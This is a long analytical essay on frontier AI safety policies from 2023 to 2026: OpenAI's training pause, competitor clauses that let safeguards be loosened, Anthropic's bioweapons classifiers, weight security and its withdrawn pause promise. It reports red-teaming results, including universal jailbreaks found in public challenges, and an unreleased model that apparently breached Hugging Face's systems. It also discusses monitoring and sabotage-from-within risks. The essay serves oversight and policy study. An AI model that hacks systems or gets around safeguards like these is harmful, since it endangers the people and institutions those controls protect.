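A rival's actions when a model reaches one of its thresholds are better evidence than its written policies. OpenAI faced this situation in summer 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

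OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring of models in training, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the "Critical" threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

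This looks like matching in practice. OpenAI, a rival with an if-then framework, stopped training at great expense six months after Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to do so. But the framework was only part of the reason, since OpenAI was also reacting to an embarrassing break-in that the framework had not been enough to prevent. OpenAI said it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and until then it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. The length of the pause and the 20% figure also come from OpenAI itself.

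OpenAI has since proposed something stricter. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this into a rule. If it does so and keeps to it, Anthropic will have a stricter commitment to match.

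### Why the frameworks spread

In its own assessment of the theory in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its policy had encouraged others to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, so the description is generous in its case. The order of events is consistent with Anthropic's account, but also with several other explanations.

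The companies may all have taken the idea from the same place. METR, then called ARC Evals, was developing responsible scaling policies before Anthropic published one. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, also credits METR with the original proposal and doesn't mention Anthropic. Companies have little reason to praise a competitor, so the omission alone doesn't show that Anthropic had no influence on OpenAI, but both companies credit METR with the idea.

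Governments were also pressing for scaling policies. Before its summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and recommended that these cover "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic welcomed this in its reply, and its first policy said that proposals from Britain, the EU and the United States had shaped the design. In late October, a few days before the summit and five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that a new team would write a policy on developing models according to their risks. Some of the planning probably began before Anthropic's announcement, because large companies rarely set up a team and give it a mandate that quickly, though OpenAI could have done so.

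The timing of the later frameworks is even stronger evidence that governments prompted companies to publish. Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs around the Paris deadline. But Mistral didn't publish one, so a government's request wasn't always enough.

The law explains some of the more recent similarities. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a second document, written to satisfy rules in California and the EU. Both documents cover hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI, and both count an incident as serious if it kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage, figures that also appear in Californian law. Anthropic's voluntary policy covers neither hacking nor manipulation. OpenAI had weakened its policy on manipulation before the rules arrived. Fortune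 (2025) reported that it had made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. Its 2026 document covers manipulation again, though OpenAI calls its approach to the risk exploratory.

Anthropic's example probably mattered, mainly at the beginning. ARC Evals had an idea but no commercial models to hold back. Anthropic showed that a company with products to sell could make such a promise without losing its customers, and it gave governments a finished text to point to when they asked other companies for the same. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably still have published something by the Seoul summit, though perhaps later than they did and in vaguer terms. The mechanism Amodei describes most often is competition for recruits and customers, but none of these companies has said that it wrote a framework because it was losing either to Anthropic.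 The evidence fits the public-oversight explanation much better, in which a company's example helps governments decide what to ask for.

### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Companies can also copy one another's exceptions. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to cover cases where another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that in such cases "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

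Anthropic had considered the same question in 2023 and answered it differently. In a footnote, it said it could lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, but it would not count the effects of other companies' models, because that could start a "race to the bottom". The main text allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as it could.

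By 2026 that line was gone. Under the April version of Anthropic's policy, the company may justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of competitors. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. According to its reviewers, every developer now allows itself to apply its rules less strictly if its rivals are laxer.

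A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's strict filter loses it customers and protects few people if another company's unprotected model will help anybody make a virus, since an attacker will use that model instead. The argument is weaker when each model is dangerous in its own right. A model that might escape its developer's control adds risk however many others are already running.

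Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose that the first careless release creates a 10% chance of disaster, and each later one adds one percentage point. Each of the next five companies can truthfully say that relaxing its safeguards makes little difference, but together they raise the risk from 10% to 15%. With clauses like these in every framework, the least careful developer can loosen the rules for all the others, which is the race to the top in reverse. This can happen without deliberate copying, since companies under the same commercial pressure may write similar exceptions independently.

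The clauses make outside checking more important, because a company that invokes one has to judge its rivals' safeguards as well as its own. Those rivals keep much of the relevant information private. A developer under pressure to release a model could convince itself that a competitor's safeguards were weaker than they were and lower its own, and the competitor could then do the same. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which would at least give critics a chance to object. They could test the rival's public filters, but they would need someone with access to the rival to judge its security or internal controls.

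## The bioweapons and security safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Some of these safeguards make it harder to get Claude's help with weapons, and anyone with an account can try to defeat them. The others protect the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run a copy. People outside Anthropic can't observe these security safeguards. If rivals copy mainly what outsiders can check, the weapons safeguards should have spread further than the security safeguards.

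Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which are required if a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them if further tests were reassuring. Amodei has since said that the safeguards cost the company sales.

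### How the classifiers work

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" describing three kinds of use: forbidden, clearly harmless, and possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons. It generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold is broader.

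Anthropic designed the bioweapons safeguards to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get it to ignore its restrictions across many questions. Experts had told Anthropic that making a bioweapon takes a long time and often fails, so an attacker would need to come back for help repeatedly. For the same reason, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the safeguards aren't meant to hide single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

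Slower monitoring systems look for attacks that the classifiers missed, and Anthropic aims to fix a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks. Organisations that pass its vetting can get exemptions for legitimate scientific work.

### What people found when they attacked them

Anthropic had been inviting outsiders to attack the classifiers since the prototype stage. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first test, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95 of jailbreaks* reported that nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, despite a $15,000 reward.

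A public challenge in February 2025 went less well for the classifiers. HackerOne, which organises such tests, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that four teams among the 339 participants passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, and another used a nearly universal one.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty attempts would still have about a 90% chance of getting at least one answer. Getting dozens of correct answers in sequence would be far harder, unless the attacker had found a universal jailbreak.

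Testing before the launch of Opus 4, including a bug bounty that paid people to report flaws, turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had remedies for them. The company then opened a new, invitation-only bounty for the classifiers on Opus 4, though it also asked for reports of universal jailbreaks on biological threats in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

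A later version did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and that it added less than one-fortieth as much computation as one of Anthropic's simpler designs. Anthropic's tests are not fully independent, because the company set the questions and decided what counted as success, but the public challenge still produced a failure that Anthropic had to acknowledge.

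### The protection of the weights

The classifiers can't stop someone who has stolen the model, because a thief can run it without them. To prevent theft, Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the model's weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it considered more unusual. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte can leave each hour, a thief who has broken in would need about six weeks to copy everything, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic called its version preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to provide that time.

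These details came from Anthropic, and outsiders had little way to check them. The company had expected ASL-3 security to require 5 to 10% of its employees, and said that 5.2% worked on security or related jobs. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and made what the company called "important suggestions", but Anthropic's report describes neither the suggestions nor its response. Anthropic also holds several standard security certificates, which required audits but don't show whether a determined thief could steal the weights. It hires experts to simulate attacks, but they report to Anthropic, and a member of the public who tried the same thing would be committing a crime.

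### The change eight days earlier

Outsiders could check the written standard, which Anthropic had just changed. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it replaced version 2.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.2. The list of attackers in the main text stayed the same. The difference was in a footnote about insiders, which was less strict than the March version.

| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
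|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic promised to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights |

The new definition of a "sophisticated" insider depends on access rather than skill. An engineer unskilled at theft counts as sophisticated if he can request temporary access to a system that handles the model weights. Both versions excluded governments that target Anthropic by compromising an insider, so the change mattered most for employees who might steal the weights for themselves, for criminals or for another company.

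Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the day after the launch. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025) welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. He didn't know how many employees the exclusion covered, because Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights. If it covered much of the technical staff, the standard would also offer less protection against outside criminals, who often break in through an employee's account.

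The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published the new text, a comparison with the old text and its reasons for the change. But it called the change a "minor revision" in its public log and didn't mention it in the launch announcement.

Anthropic gave two reasons. The danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. A second ASL-3 threshold, for models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, concerned AI systems that sabotage the company from within, so theft was again mostly irrelevant.

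The first reason is plausible for a lone employee who keeps the weights to himself. It is weaker if he sells or publishes them, since many people could then use the model without safeguards. Anthropic's activation report says that theft could give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access that is its central concern. The second reason leaves out competitors, who could use a stolen model to speed up their own AI research with less care than Anthropic.

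Given the timing, Anthropic's controls may have met the new wording but not the old. Or Anthropic may have realised, while preparing for the launch, that the old wording required protection it didn't need. Outsiders can't tell which is true. The rule requiring a second person's approval applies to the employees the new footnote excludes, so the narrower promise doesn't mean that Anthropic removed any protection. If Anthropic had published an independent audit against version 2.1, outsiders could have learned whether the company met its original standard.

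On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely also reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had not fully kept a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had dropped the promise in March and recorded the decision in its change log. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Lovely later amended the article to say that Anthropic's comparison of the versions did discuss the change.

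### A dispute over who counts as an insider

The footnote caused another argument in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that a team at one of these companies could probably steal them if a senior executive ordered it, because the team would control the buildings and machines. He thought this unlikely and didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he believed it broke the policy as written.

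Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that ASL-3 protections covered every place where the company ran its models, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. A second Anthropic employee, apparently Holden Karnofsky, said the May change had put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. This employee took "insider" to include people at partner companies, while Habryka and the people he had consulted took it to mean Anthropic's own staff.

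Habryka estimated that the broader reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. He had assumed that "sophisticated" insiders were those with such access, and after asking around, he still wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to systems instead. He promised to push for clearer wording.

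Anthropic deserves some credit for answering a critic in public. But the exchange shows that outside scrutiny could achieve little here. Habryka had to infer where the weights were stored, based on the regions where cloud companies sold access to Claude. Six months after the change, he and Anthropic were still arguing about what the standard meant, and he had no way to test whether the company met it.

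### What rivals did about biological weapons

OpenAI introduced similar safeguards at about the same time. In April 2025, five weeks before the launch of Opus 4, it released its o3 and o4-mini models with a monitor that screened requests for biological and chemical dangers. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, with stronger protections. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as having reached the "High" level for biology, without definitive evidence that it had. It also offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten test questions.

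OpenAI's precautionary reasoning and ten-question challenge closely resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI already had a monitor in April, so it was not simply reacting to the activation of ASL-3, but it could still have learned from Anthropic's earlier work. Anthropic had announced in October 2024 that it was building classifiers for this purpose, and publicly described its method in early 2025. OpenAI's own framework had included biological risks since 2023, so it had reasons to build such a system anyway.

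Google and xAI followed in August. Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after finding that the model might be approaching the company's threshold for help with weapons. xAI described filters for biological and chemical weapons in a model card for Grok 4, about six weeks after releasing the model. There is less outside evidence for both companies' safeguards than for Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

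The best independent evidence covers several companies and comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. This suggests that at least one developer had made misuse considerably harder, though none of the tested systems was secure against experts. The institute didn't name the two models, so the result doesn't show whose safeguards had improved.

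In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic counted it as a success that "some companies" had adopted similar classifiers. It didn't name the companies or claim that anyone had copied its protection of the weights.

### Why the visible half may have spread further

There are more public signs that rivals have matched Anthropic's bioweapons filters than its weight security. Rivals have announced filters, and outsiders have tried to break some of them. For weight security, there are mostly statements of intent, like those in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which don't show that either company improved its defences because Anthropic had. The evidence is thinner partly because security is hard to observe from outside, and outsiders might not know even if every rival had copied Anthropic's limits on outgoing data.

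Rivals may also have had less to copy from Anthropic's security controls. Anthropic said that many of them followed the established practices of other security-conscious organisations, which rivals could learn from directly. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, which cost a great deal to produce and would be valuable to a competitor, so they would probably spend heavily on security even if Anthropic did not exist. A bioweapons filter brings a company much less direct benefit, so outside pressure is a more likely reason for adopting one.

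Companies might adopt classifiers sooner than strict weight security even if outsiders could inspect both equally well. Strict weight security can slow researchers down every day, because they need permission to work with the models they are studying. Classifiers mostly affect a narrow range of users, and they have become much cheaper to run. Rivals could also have accepted Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks are a more likely route to a biological attack than theft of the model weights.

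So the difference fits the theory that developers are more likely to match a safeguard when outsiders can check it, but it is weak evidence. Better evidence would come from independent security audits of several developers, repeated over time and published in enough detail to compare.

Anthropic's later policy makes its security safeguards, which outsiders can't see, harder to hold to a standard. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones, a promise that testers can roughly check. For security, it promised "a number of noteworthy security controls". It advised the whole industry to make a strong argument, at this threshold, that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and it suggested precautions against "opportunistic theft". In version 2.2, stopping most opportunistic attackers was the aim of ASL-2,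 the level below ASL-3.

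## The withdrawal of the pause commitment in February 2026

In Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which had been at the centre of the policy. The company announced the change itself and published its reasons, so outsiders did not have to uncover it.

### What Anthropic had promised

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. It later called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, as Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Both write for GovAI, which researches AI governance.

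The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic widened it in version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024. Under that version, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own models would then add little risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, so if one company copied the other, it was OpenAI that copied Anthropic. Both may also have taken the idea from METR, whose original proposal for such policies suggested a similar exception.

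### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could carry out its own plan for such a model without meeting this recommendation. The plan is to research new kinds of security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test the model's alignment and publish the findings.

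The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and can revise. One goal was that by January 2027, Anthropic's internal methods would be as good at finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed in October, after the company compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic set a specific goal with a deadline and reported on it, but it also designed the comparison and judged the result, and missing the goal would not have stopped it from releasing a model.

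Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must have a report reviewed externally only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or trustees decide whether the public version leaves out that much. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. Anthropic began arranging reviews before its policy required any.

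An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
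| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals will all have highly capable models within a few months, and only one of the rivals can show that its model is safe. Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first promise to apply, and the careless rival rules out the second. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

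### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This strengthened outside checking because a review no longer depended on a model crossing the threshold.

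The threshold kept changing. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the progress they made, and Anthropic said it meant the latter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, excludes cases where AI tools only keep progress at its usual pace, even if it would have slowed to half that pace without them. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace isn't a sign of that. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

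These definitions set the threshold at which both promises to delay and the automatic requirement for external review take effect. The July version also narrowed an internal check. Anthropic had promised to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version left out too much. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions.

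### Anthropic's reasons

By its own account, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and led others to adopt similar frameworks, which then informed laws in California, New York and the EU. It had also hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about risk, and that when a model crossed one, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. Both of these hopes had failed. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials end.

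Anthropic had also hoped that governments would respond as the dangers became clearer. Instead, they moved slowly and gave priority to competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: uncertainty about thresholds weakened the public case for caution, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher safety levels. On the last point it cited RAND, which had judged its own top security level to be "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but this would have undermined the policy's intent.

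In the new policy, Anthropic adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

That argument is hard to square with the race to the top. According to the theory, when one company accepts a disadvantage by showing restraint, its rivals move towards safety too. Anthropic predicted that they would overtake it instead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Both can be true if the theory works only when the disadvantage is fairly small, a limit that Anthropic had in effect accepted.

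Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published the same day. He thought the old rules gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. Higher levels seemed to require protection against state hackers, which the company could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore faced pressure to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. He argued that Anthropic could describe the risks more honestly if crossing a threshold did not require a pause.

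Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level researcher, but it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Both facts weigh against the suspicion that the company dropped the rule because it was about to apply.

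If Karnofsky is right about the incentives, Anthropic could also have fixed them by keeping the consequences and letting somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Few organisations could have done that job in early 2026, and Anthropic called its plans for external review an experiment. But the distortion he describes came from a company judging a question whose answer could seriously harm it, and under version 3.0 Anthropic still decides when a model is highly capable.

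### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The angriest critics had believed Anthropic would keep to the old policy. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that it bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. As evidence, he pointed to an old exchange, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

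Hubinger now says he was describing the limits the policy set, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. His words can be read that way, but he had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, which suggests that he, at least, took them seriously.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also criticised the change, argued that the impression that Anthropic's commitments were firmer had helped the company recruit people worried about safety, dismiss its critics and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that the original text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, including of himself. He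 disagreed about regulation, because he thought the early policies were meant to make strict laws more likely by showing that such rules could work.

One defence of the withdrawal is that the policy had always let Anthropic revise it, and had said the company might loosen its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Karnofsky wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and said a pause had never been a central goal of the project. He also thought that pausing alone in the current climate would make Anthropic look "deluded" and help its competitors raise money and recruit. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn.

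These points show that Anthropic had the right to change the policy, but not that the change was small. The old exception applied only if a careless rival had reached a threshold or was about to, and Anthropic had to explain why its own models added little risk. Mowshowitz says Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. That slightly overstates the change, because the company still promises to delay if it has a large lead. But with a rival a few months behind, Anthropic would have had to stop under the old policy and no longer has to. Most readers would have taken "revisable" to mean new tests and better safeguards, and fewer would have expected the duty to stop to disappear.

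Almost nobody in the debate wanted Anthropic to pause purely because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he also thought people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had broken the old rules.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They compared three options: Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly and offered more transparency in return. They thought the second would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding, and they preferred the third. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A report admitting to unacceptable risk while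 defending a release would not, in their view, provoke the same reaction. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

The comparison is persuasive about what Anthropic should have done in 2026, but the earlier years also matter for the race to the top. For two and a half years, Anthropic received credit for a promise it never had to act on, including from recruits choosing between employers. If those recruits now discount its promises, they will have less reason to prefer a company that makes a promise it intends to keep.

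### What the criticism changed

Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises TIME's report. Most of the mainstream press then described it as a retreat from Anthropic's core safety promise. Anthropic did not restore the commitment. It clarified the policy in April and credited readers with prompting the changes. The policy now says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but the clarifications added no obligation to stop.

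Scrutiny is supposed to expose a gap between what a company says and what it does, but Anthropic closed the gap in advance by changing what it said. In a simple model, a leader keeps a practice only if it would lose more from being exposed for dropping it than from keeping it. Exposure was certain here because Anthropic withdrew the commitment openly, so only the size of the penalty mattered. A penalty of 40 protects a practice that costs 10, but not one that costs 100, and a pause lasting years would be extremely expensive. A company probably also loses less by openly withdrawing a promise than by being caught breaking it. The honesty is welcome, but the smaller penalty limits what exposure can enforce.

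Evidence that the public penalized Anthropic for the change is hard to find. The dispute with the Pentagon that sent Claude to the top of the App Store charts happened within days of it, and that much bigger story obscured any harm to Anthropic's reputation among ordinary customers. The people who knew the policy best may have reacted more harshly. In November, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that criticism was mounting from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. Anthropic has recruited from this community, so the damage could affect hiring, which outsiders would struggle to measure.

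The change also made critics' job harder. Under the old policy, they could ask whether Anthropic had carried on without the safeguards it had specified. Now they have to judge whether the argument in a long Risk Report is sound, and some of the evidence is confidential. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparent reporting, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that raises an alarm. Such a moment would also have given journalists and legislators something simple to react to.

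Karnofsky's view of the race to the top has moved in the same direction. He used to picture companies competing over the text of their policies. He now expects sincere employees at some companies to do good things, and other companies to compete to match the "visible aspects" of those things. He adds that outside pressure can push an indifferent company to improve only if the pressure responds to what companies actually do. If he is right, version 3.0 depends more on outside checking than earlier versions did.

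On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although no promise required it to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

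The six-week pause is good evidence against the most cynical explanation for the February withdrawal, that Anthropic never meant to pause for anything. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit to being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and sacrificed something important to do so, and six weeks goes some way toward meeting that condition. But a voluntary pause gives outsiders little to hold the company to. Under the old policy, critics could at least have compared a decision to resume with a written standard for the safeguards.

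### What rivals did next

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. By their count, 11 companies had followed Anthropic in adopting a framework, so its example could presumably lower standards as well as raise them.

A week after the change, Axios reported that AI companies were loosening their guardrails, but it described changes only to Anthropic's safety framework. By July, the Future of Life Institute was reporting that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. Both had issued new versions of their frameworks in April, two months after Anthropic. The timing is consistent with imitation, but the three companies also faced the same competition and political climate. It is unclear whether either rival cited Anthropic's decision or was influenced by it.

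OpenAI's training pause in August shows that Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment didn't stop a rival from going further, at least for a time. But OpenAI was also reacting to the Hugging Face break-in.

Williams and Freund also hoped that rivals would copy the new Risk Reports and Roadmaps. Meta's April framework provides for reports on models used inside the company, which resembles one of the better features of Anthropic's policy. But Meta may have been responding to California law, which already requires developers to submit quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

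## The delayed release of Mythos and other costly decisions

In spring 2026, soon after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability. Amodei later listed the delay among nine recent decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. He was answering a critic who had listed nine actions that seemed to show the opposite.

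### The Mythos delay

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

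Constantin reports that Amodei gave a fuller account in October, saying that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and didn't make them generally available until stronger cyber safeguards were in place. He estimated that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Outsiders could confirm that Anthropic restricted the model and released it publicly about two months after announcing it. The claim that the delay lasted another two months depends on Amodei's statement about February. Developers rarely release a model as soon as they have trained it, so some of that time would probably have gone to ordinary testing, and the delay Anthropic added for safety may have been shorter than four months.

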